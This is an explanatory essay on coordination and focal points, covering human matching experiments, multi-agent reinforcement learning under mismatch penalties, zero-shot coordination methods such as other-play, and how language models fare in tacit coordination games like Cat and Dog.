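People might match just because they have similar tastes. To check this, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, asked participants first to pick whatever they liked, and then to guess what somebody else had picked. An option has *primary salience* if it appeals to people who have no reason to match, and *secondary salience* if people expect others to pick it.

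Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden compared three instructions in *Explaining Focal Points* (2010), using 14 questions in Amsterdam and 14 in Nottingham. Participants either picked an option freely, guessed a partner's choice, or tried to coordinate with a partner. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the Nottingham results as a normalised index, which is the match rate divided by the rate expected by chance. The index averaged 1.20 for picking, 1.98 for guessing and 2.18 for coordinating. People therefore matched much more often when they tried to coordinate than when they followed their own tastes. But on a question with five options, an index of 2.18 means that only 44% of pairs match, compared with 20% by chance.

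The Dutch and English participants also seem to have used different rules. Given Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, 17% of Dutch participants guessed Mannheim, the only non-capital, but 44% chose it when trying to coordinate. Given Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, 51% of English participants guessed Paris and 61% chose it when trying to coordinate. Choosing the odd one out and choosing the most famous city both work within a group that shares the rule, but on the English list the first rule selects Calais and the second selects Paris.

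In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) found that people can fail to coordinate on the odd one out when the options are famous. Each student shuffled three cards, so that partners could not coordinate by card order, and earned $5 for choosing the same card as a partner. When the cards named two obscure American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin, which gives a match rate of 47%. When the cards named Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, students split almost evenly among the three, and the match rate fell to 33%, the same as chance.

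The students could easily see that Shanghai was the odd one out. When the task was instead to choose the card that differed from the others, 92% chose it. Gneezy and Rottenstreich suggest that famous options lead people to ask which one others will find appealing, even though a rule such as "take the odd one out" would work better for the pair.

### When each player slightly prefers a different option

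Focal points also weaken when the players' interests differ slightly. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked people to choose between the Sears Tower and a less famous Chicago skyscraper. When a match at either building paid each player $100, 90% chose the Sears Tower, for a match rate of 82%. When a match instead paid one player $101 and the other $100, with a different player getting the larger sum at each building, only 60% chose the Sears Tower. If players in both roles chose it at that rate, they would match 52% of the time.

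The sums were imaginary, according to the instructions in the web appendix, but the effect also appears with real money. Parravano and Poulsen found match rates of about 50% when each letter paid one player £5 and the other £6, and tripling these amounts did not raise the rate.

These games are small versions of the battle of the sexes, in which players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Two robots with one owner avoid this conflict because they share a goal. Robots from different firms might face it if one would save a second by passing on the left and the other by passing on the right. A near tie is less worrying when both robots prefer the same side, provided they measure the difference in the same way.

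### How language models compare

Aharon and colleagues put the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 language models. Their main analysis uses seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download: three from Meta's Llama family, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-oss. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orders of the options. Under the "coordinate" instruction, the researchers told each model that its partner was another language model and that a mismatch would earn nothing.

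The table gives average normalised indices for people and for two model families. The "culture" prompt, described below, applies only to models.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate with "culture" prompt | | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
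| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, coordinate with "culture" prompt | | 2.66 | 2.31 |

The models' clearest advantage over people is in picking, where nobody is trying to match. Asking people to coordinate raises their index by 65% in Amsterdam and 82% in Nottingham, but asking the models raises theirs by only 8% to 13%. Most of the models' matching therefore seems to come from habits they share whether or not they are asked to coordinate. These habits are useful between related models but less dependable between unrelated ones.

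When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, the models remained competitive with people in Amsterdam, but people in Nottingham clearly did better than the models at guessing and coordinating. Even this comparison favors the models, because about one in seven pairs of answers comes from a single model, which is more likely to agree with itself than with another model.

The largest failures were on questions with an answer that seemed obvious to people:

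- Asked to choose among five times of the week, most people who were trying to match chose Saturday night. The models split between two answers.
- Among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida. The models tended to take whichever option came first in the list, although the order varied.
- Among five prizes, people overwhelmingly chose "win money", with an index of 4.33 out of 5. The models most often chose "win chocolate", and their index was 2.71.

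When asked to choose a year from a list, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number, while people were more likely to choose 2000.

### Why more reasoning did not help

GPT-oss has low, medium and high reasoning settings. Aharon and colleagues found no clear improvement in matching at the higher settings, and sometimes a decline. The larger GPT-oss model often produced long arguments that ended in an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option. The options were listed in random order, so the first option was not the same for every player.

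This fits the symmetry argument. Reasoning can help an agent find a clue that its partner also uses, but it cannot create one. More reasoning can also turn up more clues, which gives the agents more ways to disagree. At the high setting, the model often chose 1978 for Nottingham because the local football club, Nottingham Forest, won the league that year.

The main experiments used models weaker than today's leading systems. Aharon and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4 and two Gemini models, but treat those results as supplementary. Newer models may be better at judging which clues a partner will use.

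### What the "culture" prompt adds

Two of the three prompt changes meant to improve matching had little overall effect on the mixed group of models. One, a "saliency" prompt, recommended choosing an option entirely different from the rest. The other, an "all-features" prompt, listed four ways an option can stand out and ranked them.

The "culture" prompt worked much better. For Nottingham, it told the model that it and its human partner were both from the city, and that it should choose what the two of them would like. On the question about times of the week, the models then chose Saturday night in nearly all cases, and the index reached 4.74 out of 5. The prompt did not fix the models' answers to the question about American states. With the "saliency" prompt, the models mostly switched to Ontario, the only Canadian option, and their index of 2.86 almost equalled the human figure of 2.88.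 But the index only measures agreement within a group, and people had matched on Florida, so the two groups would often have failed to coordinate with each other.

Aharon and colleagues therefore also mixed answers from people and the larger GPT-oss model. Without a special prompt, the index for coordinating in Nottingham was about 1.31, which is 0.87 lower than for people alone. If the mix was half and half, a quarter of the pairs were two people, a quarter were two model answers, and half were a person and a model. An average of 1.31 would then mean that the person–model pairs matched at no more than about the chance rate. The "culture" prompt reduced the loss from 0.87 to 0.49 in Nottingham and from 0.54 to 0.09 in Amsterdam.

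### A bargaining game with a small penalty

Aharon and colleagues also used the Bargaining Table, a game that penalizes mismatches. Two players have squares on a 9 × 9 board that also holds several disks of different values. Without talking, each player assigns every disk to themselves or the other player. If they agree on who gets a disk, that player receives its value. If they disagree, each loses 20% of that value. Any division they agree on is an equilibrium, but each player would like more of the disks. The layout offers a focal rule of giving each disk to the nearer player.

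GPT-oss played much like a program that follows this rule. Over ten games, two people earned about 51 points, while a person and GPT-oss earned about 61. The larger model did better than the smaller one, but more reasoning again did not help.

Two players who claimed every disk lost 20.8 points each, so the disks were worth 104 points in total. These totals imply that two people disagreed over about 36% of the disks' value, and a person and GPT-oss over about 30%. The pairs still gained points overall because the penalty was small. At a 30% disagreement rate, a pair would lose points overall if each player's penalty were more than about 1.2 times the value of the disk.

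### What these match rates are worth when a crash is severe

In the experiments with equally good options, players got nothing for a mismatch and had no safe action. To give a sense of how much risk such match rates could justify, the last column of the table applies the robots' payoffs to them. It uses the break-even formula to find the largest L at which going ahead is worth at least as much as waiting.

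| Choice | Match rate | Largest L |
|---|---|---|
| Nottingham questions, people coordinating (five options) | 44% | 4 |
| A or B for £5 | 72% | 18 |
| Sears Tower or another building for $100 | 82% | 34 |
| Times of the week, models with "culture" prompt | 95% | 144 |
| A or B for £15 | 96% | 182 |

At L = 990, the robots need a match rate of 99.2%, and none of these groups comes close. An agent that knows the popular choice can beat its group's average. For example, 47 of the 48 students playing for £15 chose A, so an agent that always chose A would match 98% of them. But at the usual 95% confidence level, a sample of only 48 cannot rule out a true share as low as 90.5%, which is too low to justify going ahead even at L = 90.

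People might look harder for a focal point if a mismatch would hurt them. Parravano and Poulsen offer some indirect support. Their players' match rate was 75% when the prize was £0.50, 72% at £5 and 96% at £15. They suggest that high stakes make people think harder about how to match. Standard theory predicts no such effect, since multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the equilibria unchanged. The model by Kets and colleagues likewise implies that L does not affect how often players match on A or B.

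However, this experiment varied the prize for matching, and nobody could lose money. Parravano and Poulsen cite other experiments in which possible losses greatly changed people's choices, but those used stag hunts and other games without label-based focal points. Few experiments appear to have varied the mismatch penalty while keeping the good options equal, so it is unclear whether a severe penalty would make people follow a focal point more reliably or make them doubt that their partner will follow it.

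## Can agents learn to coordinate when each mismatch is costly?

A focal point has to work at the first meeting, but agents that meet repeatedly can also learn from earlier meetings. Suppose the corridor has no doorway, and two robots each toss a fair coin to choose a side at every meeting until they match, then keep to that side from then on. Half of all pairs match at the first meeting, a quarter crash once before matching, and an eighth crash twice. Pairs crash once on average, so learning by trial and error brings an expected loss of L, plus the value of the clean pass that the crash replaced.

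Learning to coordinate can be worth these losses if the robots will meet often. With the doorway back, two robots that always wait lose 8 points at every meeting, while two that learn lose 10 + L in total, on average. At L = 90, learning is better on average from the 13th meeting, and at L = 990 after about 125. Losses vary widely between pairs, though, and one pair in eight crashes three times or more. If the first crash puts the robots out of service, half of all pairs never use what they learned.

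### Building a precedent

*Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) analyses repeated games between players who want the same thing but cannot be sure which of several equally good actions their partner will choose. The players use precedents as focal points. Once two robots have passed each other on the left, for example, their shared history distinguishes left from right, even if they have no common names for the sides.

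A third option can speed this up. *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) sets out a rule that two robots could use in a corridor with three equally good lanes. At the first meeting, each robot picks a lane at random. If they match, they keep that lane. If they don't, they both take the lane neither used at the next meeting. They don't need shared names for the lanes, because each robot only has to see where the other went. With two lanes, a crash doesn't help them choose, since each lane had one robot in it.

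Under this rule, the average number of crashes falls from 1 to 2/3, and no pair crashes more than once. But the chance of at least one crash rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because a pair is less likely to match on the first attempt with three lanes than with two. Adding the third lane therefore helps when damage accumulates with each crash, but makes things worse when the pair can't recover from even one.

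In some of their examples, Haller and Crawford also find that players should sometimes begin with an action that is worse in the short run, in the hope of setting a useful precedent. Similarly, if one robot waits at the doorway while the other keeps left, nobody crashes, and both have now seen a robot keep left. Suppose each robot waits with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks a side at random, until either one robot has passed a waiting partner or both have passed on the same side. From then on, both use that side. Only about 1 crash occurs for every 37 pairs. At L = 990, the average total loss from learning falls from 1,000 points to about 70, and learning beats permanent waiting from the seventh meeting.

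Both robots still have to interpret the precedent the same way. Goyal and Janssen point out that after a match in a two-option game, "do the same again" and "alternate from now on" are equally good plans if both players follow them. If one robot repeats and the other alternates, they crash at their next meeting. Any finite run of passes without a crash fits many such rules, so Goyal and Janssen conclude that agents already need one convention to learn another. They accept that the three-option rule avoids this difficulty, because it is the only best plan for players without shared labels. Their argument is sound for two options, although most people would find repeating far more natural than alternating.

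They raise a related problem for agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The game theorists Kalai and Lehrer proved that such agents eventually predict each other correctly if, roughly speaking, each initially gave some probability to what its partner actually does. A robot whose partner always keeps right might instead be certain that the partner will switch to the left sooner or later, and think at every meeting that the switch has probably come. It would then keep left every time, crashing at every meeting and never learning.

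### Learning from rewards alone

The robots so far have known the payoffs and seen each other's choices. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent may know neither. It tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that paid well. In a simple form of *Q-learning*, the agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each action a is worth, and after receiving a reward r it moves that estimate a fraction α of the way towards r:

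Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)).

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, compared two kinds of agent. An *independent learner* estimates only the value of its own actions and may not know that it has a partner. A *joint-action learner* sees what its partner did, estimates the value of every joint action and counts how often the partner has chosen each option. In a game with a reward of 10 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, independent learners soon learned to match, settling on each of the two possible matches in about half the trials. Joint-action learners did only slightly better, because they averaged their joint-action estimates over the partner's likely actions before choosing, which gave them roughly the same values as independent learners.

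Claus and Boutilier then introduced the *penalty game*, in which some mismatches cost k, a number that is zero or negative.

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent 1: b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: c** | k | 0 | 10 |

Actions a and c resemble the two sides of the corridor, with k in place of −L. Action b resembles the doorway, except that it gives a reward of 2 only if both agents choose it.

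Early in learning, both agents choose more or less at random. Against a random partner, a and c each average (10 + 0 + k)/3, while b averages (0 + 2 + 0)/3, so the best actions look worse than b when k is below −8. At k = −100, a averages −30 and b averages 0.67. Each agent starts to choose b more often, which makes b the best reply for the other, and the pair ends up with a payoff of 2 instead of 10. In results averaged over 100 trials, Claus and Boutilier found that joint-action learners became less likely to reach a payoff of 10 as the penalty grew, and they report the same general pattern for independent learners.

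Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call this failure *relative overgeneralisation*. Agents settle on a worse equilibrium because each agent's action in it is the better choice against an arbitrary partner. The corridor has the same problem when L is above 6, since waiting then does better than going ahead against a partner that chooses at random. Waiting is a mistake when the partner is also learning and the two could have settled on a side.

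The 1998 result depends heavily on how quickly the agents stop experimenting. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, ran ordinary independent learners on the penalty game at k = −100 for 3,000 rounds. A "temperature" controlled how random their choices were, and it shrank by a fixed percentage each round. When it shrank by 10% a round, no pair reached a payoff of 10. At 1% a round, 62% of pairs did, and 97% did at 0.3%. The figure fell to 73% at 0.2%, probably because the agents were still experimenting when the trial ended. A designer who doesn't know the game in advance would struggle to pick the right schedule.

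Claus and Boutilier's *climbing game* has only one best joint action, but the penalty for a mismatch can still keep agents from reaching it. Both agents get 11 if both choose a, 7 if both choose b and 5 if both choose c, but −30 if one chooses a and the other b. Random exploration makes c look best, so both agents start with c and get 5. One then discovers that switching to b raises the payoff to 6, and the other follows, which raises it to 7. They stay there because if either tries a alone, both get −30.

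### Discounting bad results

Several methods counter the trap by giving less weight to bad results, on the assumption that a partner's experiments caused them. *Optimistic* learning discounts them the most. In the version that Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, an agent raises its estimate when an action does better than before and never lowers it. After a single match on *a*, the agent's estimate for *a* stays at 10, whatever penalties follow.

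Claus and Boutilier tested optimistic joint-action learners, which rated each action by the best payoff it could bring. This left a and c tied at 10, and at k = −10 the agents did poorly because they could not agree on which of the two to choose. When the agents instead weighted the best payoff by the chance that the partner would choose the matching action, they reached a payoff of 10 every time. Lauer and Riedmiller's agents break the tie by changing their preferred action only when another has a strictly higher estimate. If two agents first match on a, both receive 10 and adopt a in the same round. A later match on c also pays 10, but this is no improvement, so neither switches. The shared reward thus coordinates the agents even though neither can see what the other did. As Wei and Luke note, the method works only if both agents use it.

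*Hysteretic* learning, which Matignon and colleagues developed, lowers estimates, but more slowly than it raises them. It moves an estimate toward each new reward by a fraction α of the difference if the reward is higher than the estimate, and by a smaller fraction β if it is lower. Suppose an agent values action a at 10 and then receives −100. With α = 0.1, ordinary Q-learning cuts the estimate to −1, while hysteretic learning with β = 0.01 cuts it only to 8.9.

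A short calculation shows how much protection this gives. Against a random partner, an estimate v for action a comes to rest where the upward and downward pulls balance:

α(10 − v) = β(v − 0) + β(v − k).

The same calculation for b shows that a looks better than b as long as k is above −8α/β. Ordinary Q-learning has α = β, which gives the earlier threshold of −8. With α ten times β, the threshold is −80. At k = −990, α/β must exceed about 124, so a larger penalty requires an agent that gives penalties less weight.

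A *lenient* learner starts out optimistic and becomes realistic. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has its own temperature, which falls a little whenever the agent uses that action. At the default settings, an agent takes into account about 2% of disappointing results at first, when the temperature is 50, and about 39% once it has fallen to 2.

### When rewards are random

Optimism misleads an agent when a high reward came from luck rather than a partner's good choice. In one variant of the climbing game, both agents choosing b yields 14 or 0 with equal chance, for an average of 7. An optimistic agent remembers the 14 and prefers b to a, even though both choosing a always yields 11. In another variant every reward is random, and a mismatch between a and b yields 5 or −65 with equal chance, but an optimistic agent learns only from the 5.

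Wei and Luke tuned each method's settings to each game, then ran the method 10,000 times on that game. The table shows the share of runs in which the agents learned the best joint action.

| Learner | Penalty game, k = −10 | Climbing game | Climbing, one random payoff | Climbing, all payoffs random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 100% | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Optimistic | 100% | 100% | 28% | 39% |
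| Hysteretic | 100% | 100% | 75% | 26% |
| Lenient | 100% | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Lenient learning clearly does best when rewards are random, although Wei and Luke were testing their own method. The games are also tiny, with two agents and three actions each. At k = −10, even ordinary Q-learning almost always succeeds, so a tie between equally good joint actions is not hard to resolve when the penalty for a mismatch is mild.

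### Disasters on the way to a good outcome

These percentages measure only where the agents end up, not how many penalties they take while learning. Optimistic, hysteretic and lenient learning guard against settling for a mediocre outcome, but they do little to prevent repeated heavy penalties on the way to the best one. In Matignon and colleagues' most successful schedule for ordinary Q-learning, play stays close to random for roughly the first 1,300 rounds, and random play incurs the penalty in 2 rounds out of 9. Each of the 97% of pairs that succeeded had therefore probably taken more than 200 penalties of −100.

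Discounting bad results can make this worse. Wei and Luke describe a run of the penalty game in which two extremely lenient agents both valued a and c at nearly 10 until about round 6,500. Then one agent settled on a, and the other followed about 250 rounds later. Agents that choose between a and c without coordinating incur the penalty about half the time, so a delay this long could mean thousands of penalties.

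Matignon and colleagues also counted penalties in a pursuit task, where two predators on a grid earned 10 for catching a prey together and lost 50 for colliding or attacking alone. Over the last 1,000 test trials, optimistic agents incurred 6,109 penalties, hysteretic agents 3,333 and ordinary Q-learners 2,325. The ordinary learners also caught the fewest prey. The optimistic agents caught about 25 per trial, so on these figures they lost more from penalties than they earned from captures. The hysteretic agents caught about 40 per trial and earned much more than they lost.

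Experimenting remains dangerous after the agents have settled. Matignon and colleagues note that if each of n agents experiments with probability ε, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. Two robots that each try the other side in 1% of meetings will crash in about 2% of them, but at L = 990 they can tolerate crashes in only 0.8%. Risk-sensitive learning, which gives bad outcomes extra weight, would steer agents away from such experiments, but it would also make A and B look even worse compared with the doorway.

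Learning is much safer when only one agent has to do it. Wei and Luke found this by accident in a two-stage game. Two optimistic agents learned the right actions in only 21% of runs, but an optimistic agent paired with a lenient one did so in almost all of them. The optimistic agent settled early, and the lenient one then adapted to a partner that had stopped changing. The same pairing almost never succeeded in the climbing games with random rewards, so it isn't reliable in general. In the corridor, though, if one robot always keeps left, the other can wait in the doorway once, see which side its partner takes and use that side from then on. The robots lose 8 points this way and never crash, provided that they don't both decide to be the one that never changes.

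## What happens when separately built agents meet for the first time?

Two robots that learned together to keep left have solved the problem only for each other. Suppose another pair, trained in a different factory, learned to keep right. Each pair gets 10 whenever its two robots meet, but a robot gets −L when it meets one from the other pair.

Researchers test an agent with its training partner or a copy of itself in *self-play*, and with an independently produced partner in *cross-play*. If training is equally likely to settle on either side, robots that coordinate perfectly in self-play do no better in cross-play, on average, than if each had picked a side by tossing a coin.

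*Zero-shot coordination* means coordinating with a partner at the first meeting, without having practised together or communicated beforehand. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ask which learning method designers should agree to use if they must build agents separately, for games they do not yet know. The designers may share the method, but not the trained agents or any common names for the actions.

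Hu and colleagues compared how well agents play with their training partners and with unfamiliar agents in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and use a limited number of hints to tell each other what to play. The researchers trained 12 agents with one self-play method, varying only the random starting point and the network design. The agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with one another. One agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took it to mean "play your second card".

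### Training with relabelled partners

*Other-play*, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, changes self-play in one respect. During training, it randomly renames the options for one agent's partner, using only renamings that leave the game itself unchanged. If J is the average payoff, π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' strategies and φ is a random renaming, other-play looks for the strategies that maximise

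the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

In the lever game, two agents that have never met each pull one of ten levers. They score 1 if they both pull the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and 0 if they pull different levers. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 in training, but two separately trained agents settle on the same lever only one time in nine. Other-play is a training method that randomly changes the partner's names for the nine equal levers, so an agent that always pulls "lever 3" averages only 0.11 even in training. The 0.9 lever keeps its name because no other lever has the same score. Other-play agents therefore learned to pull it, and they scored 0.9 both in training and with separately trained partners.

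In the corridor, other-play would swap A and B for the partner half the time, so a robot that always keeps left would do no better than one that tosses a coin. Other-play therefore learns to wait when L is above 6, the same answer the symmetry argument gives. It can also find such answers by training in games too large to analyse by hand, but the designer has to specify which renamings leave the game unchanged.

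Hu and colleagues applied other-play to Hanabi by renaming the five card colours, which are interchangeable. The average cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32, with almost no loss in self-play. Training the agents to predict which of their own cards were playable also helped. Agents trained this way averaged 17.65 in cross-play without other-play and 22.07 with it. Some private codes survived the renaming, such as one agent's use of a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

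Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Even with the other-play agent, 45% of the games ended early because the players had made too many wrong plays, compared with 85% with the self-play agent.

### Why some ties survive

Other-play can still leave a tie between whole strategies, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In their example, two agents choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They score 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and each agent sees the other's first choice before the second round. Since the levers are interchangeable, the agents can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can guarantee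 another match either by both repeating their choice or by both switching.

After matching in the first round, both agents can repeat their actions or both can switch, and each plan averages 0.5 over the two rounds. The first round averages 0. Half of all pairs match in it and then earn 1 in the second, while the other half choose at random again and average 0. The two plans score equally under other-play, and separate training runs produced both. If one agent repeats and the other switches, every pair that matched in the first round mismatches in the second, and the average falls to −0.5. Goyal and Janssen raised this difficulty about precedents.

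Treutlein and colleagues repair the method with a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several pairs of agents with other-play and keeps the pair that scores highest. The score comes from a neural network with random weights, which all the designers generate from the same *random seed*, a number that fixes a computer's random choices. The network's input is a record of play that keeps only patterns, such as "the same lever as before", so the designers don't need common names for the levers. When each designer chose among 32 trained pairs, cross-play scores came close to the best possible.

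They also prove that no method can do better if designers share a method but no labels. This result led them to doubt the definition of the problem. Zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary agreements, but the best solution to the formal problem relies on a shared random seed, which is as arbitrary as a shared side of the corridor. A preference for simple plans, which would favour repeating over switching, seems more reasonable, but the formal problem does not distinguish such a rule from one based on a random seed.

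In another of their games, one agent has an extra task in the final round. Other-play uses this irrelevant difference to decide which agent should switch levers after a mismatch. Either agent could be the one to switch, so two designers may again choose differently. Treutlein and colleagues think the agents should keep choosing at random instead, although this scores lower under the formal definition. They suggest letting designers share broad ideas about learning but not seeds, parameters or code, and they concede that this line is vague.

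A tie-breaking rule of this kind can't help two robots that meet only once. It might select the plan "always choose A", but without common labels the robots may use A to mean different sides.

### Following a partner's attention

Agents that share no clue beforehand might create one during the meeting. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) explores this possibility. In its task, two agents look at five cards for seven steps, and then each privately picks one. They receive a reward of 1 if they pick the same card and 0 otherwise.

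Ordinary self-play agents always matched the partner they had trained with, but matched strangers only one time in five, the rate expected by chance. Other-play agents did no better than chance even with their own training partners. Their training had shuffled the colours and positions of the cards separately for each agent, which removed every clue they might have used to match, and no card stood out the way the 0.9 lever did.

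Benintendi and colleagues then let each agent see which parts of the scene its partner's network had weighted most heavily at the previous step. They also trained each agent to attend to the cards its partner was about to attend to. Separately trained agents now converged on the same card over the seven steps and matched 82% of the time. Their match rate fell back to chance if the researchers removed the shuffling, the view of the partner's attention or the training to focus on cards.

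This is consistent with the symmetry argument, because visible attention is a form of communication. The robots would need a similar signal, such as seeing each other begin to turn in time to react. Even a match rate of 82% is too low to justify going ahead when a crash would be severe. The new method's advantage was also less clear in a cooking game where the agents could see little of each other's surroundings. With strangers, it averaged 132 points and the best alternative averaged 125, a difference within the margin of error. Benintendi and colleagues have not tested the method with human partners, and its training requires software that can pick out the relevant objects.

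### Language models in Cat and Dog

Language models can play a new game from a written description, without training on it. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ability helps models from different developers coordinate. Much of their analysis uses a small game called Cat and Dog, in which both players always receive the same reward.

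Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with equal chances. Bob is behind a wall. Alice can turn on a light that Bob can see or leave it off, both without penalty. She can also remove the wall, for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, for a reward of 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and receive 0.5.

The pair can earn 10 with the convention "light on means cat" or with "light on means dog". Suppose that Alice and Bob each adopt one of these independently, with equal chances. They adopt the same one half the time, so signalling averages

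½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0.

Removing the wall gives a payoff of −5 + 10 = 5 if Bob names the animal he can see. If q is the chance that the two players use the same convention, signalling gives an average payoff of 20q − 10, which is better than 5 only if q is above 0.75.

Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partners would be independent and that they should aim for high cross-play scores. *Text agents* chose each move as it came up. *Code agents* wrote a program for both roles, Alice and Bob, before the game, and the researchers then paired the Alice from one program with the Bob from another.

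Text agents from different developers averaged well below 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either convention and that removing the wall would guarantee 5 points. It tried for 10 instead by turning the light on, reasoning that this usually corresponds to the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, did not consider declining to guess. It reasoned that a light naturally means an active warning and guessed "dog", which lost the pair 10 points.

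In a later experiment with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, the twelve pairings of different models averaged about 2.9, though each pairing played only five games. Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall in all 20 of its games as Alice, although its predecessor had relied on the light.

The table gives average scores for code agents based on five models. The last column shows the effect of giving all the models written principles, which are described below.

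| Programs paired | No shared principles | With shared principles |
|---|---|---|
| A program with itself | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| Two programs by the same model | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| Programs by different models | −0.51 | 4.46 |

Without shared principles, programs by different models failed in 51% of games and scored close to 0, the score random conventions would give. Many programs paired the cat with "on" because each came first in its list. Others treated the light as a binary digit, with "off" as 0, and paired the cat with "off". Alphabetical order isn't dependable across languages either, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

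### Copies, reasoning effort and newer models

Hayler and colleagues told models that their partner was an identical copy, to test whether the arbitrary habits that copies share would help them coordinate. As Alice, GPT-5.2 then removed the wall in only about 5% of trials, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. Bob learns nothing from a light that is always on, so any guess he makes averages 0. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall about half the time on seeing a dog, down from more than 95%.

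Most of the models had no consistent sense of the "natural" convention, though they acted as if they did. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, regularly using "light on means cat" and so coordinating well with itself. Cat and Dog is also harder for copies than simple matching, because Alice and Bob have different tasks and read different prompts, so a habit helps only if it links the light to the same animal in both roles.

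Greater reasoning effort had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.2 at its low setting and 0.9 at its high one, because longer reasoning more often led it to assume a shared convention that did not exist. Three stronger models removed the wall more often at higher settings, but the size of the increase varied widely.

| Share of trials in which Alice removes the wall | Low effort | Medium | High |
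|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is newer and more capable than GPT-5.2, yet it took the safe action far less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, took it more often than Gemini 3 Pro. The GPT models removed the wall more often when Hayler and colleagues described the signals as a red and a blue light instead of "on" and "off", although the payoffs were the same.

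It's unclear why the models signal so readily. Hayler and colleagues point to a failure to notice that no convention exists, weak reasoning about how a partner will read a signal, and a strong aversion to giving up the 5 points. Their experiments do not separate these causes.

### Shared principles across nine tasks

The principles in the earlier table are an example of what Hayler and colleagues call a *coordination-friendly definition*, a short text on coordination that all developers would give their agents. The handwritten version tells an agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. To identify one, the agent checks whether a different signal would have worked equally well and whether the two players' roles could be reversed.

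The researchers tested this text on nine tasks, using Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 as text agents. They counted a game as a failure if its score fell to a cut-off set for that task. Each model played with itself, so the results do not measure how well models from different developers would play together.

| Task | Grok: failures | Grok, with principles | GPT-5.2: failures | GPT-5.2, with principles |
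|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Ten rounds of a similar signalling game | 4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| The same, with scrambled signals | 8% | 4% | 14% | 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi, one best convention | 23% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi, two equal conventions | 21% | 3% | 20% | 13% |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Matching on an 11 × 11 grid | 34% | 3% | 22% | 16% |
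| Ten rounds of levers with scrambled numbers | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Hayler and colleagues consider the failure rates high in all nine tasks except Narrow Tunnel and the levers. Some of the differences are small. Each figure comes from 50 or 100 games, so 4% can mean as few as two games. The principles reduced failures in six tasks for Grok and five for GPT-5.2.

Brittle Bridge is the task most like a corridor with a large L. Two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. Either agent can go first. They lose 1,000 points if the bridge collapses and one point for each turn. Without the principles, Grok averaged −150 points, which is what seven collapses in 50 games would produce. With them it averaged −16, so the bridge cannot have collapsed in any game. The failure rate still doubled, because long delays also count as failures and the agents often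 waited for each other to step onto the bridge. The principles look harmful if judged only by failure rate, but an owner who feared a collapse would gladly accept them.

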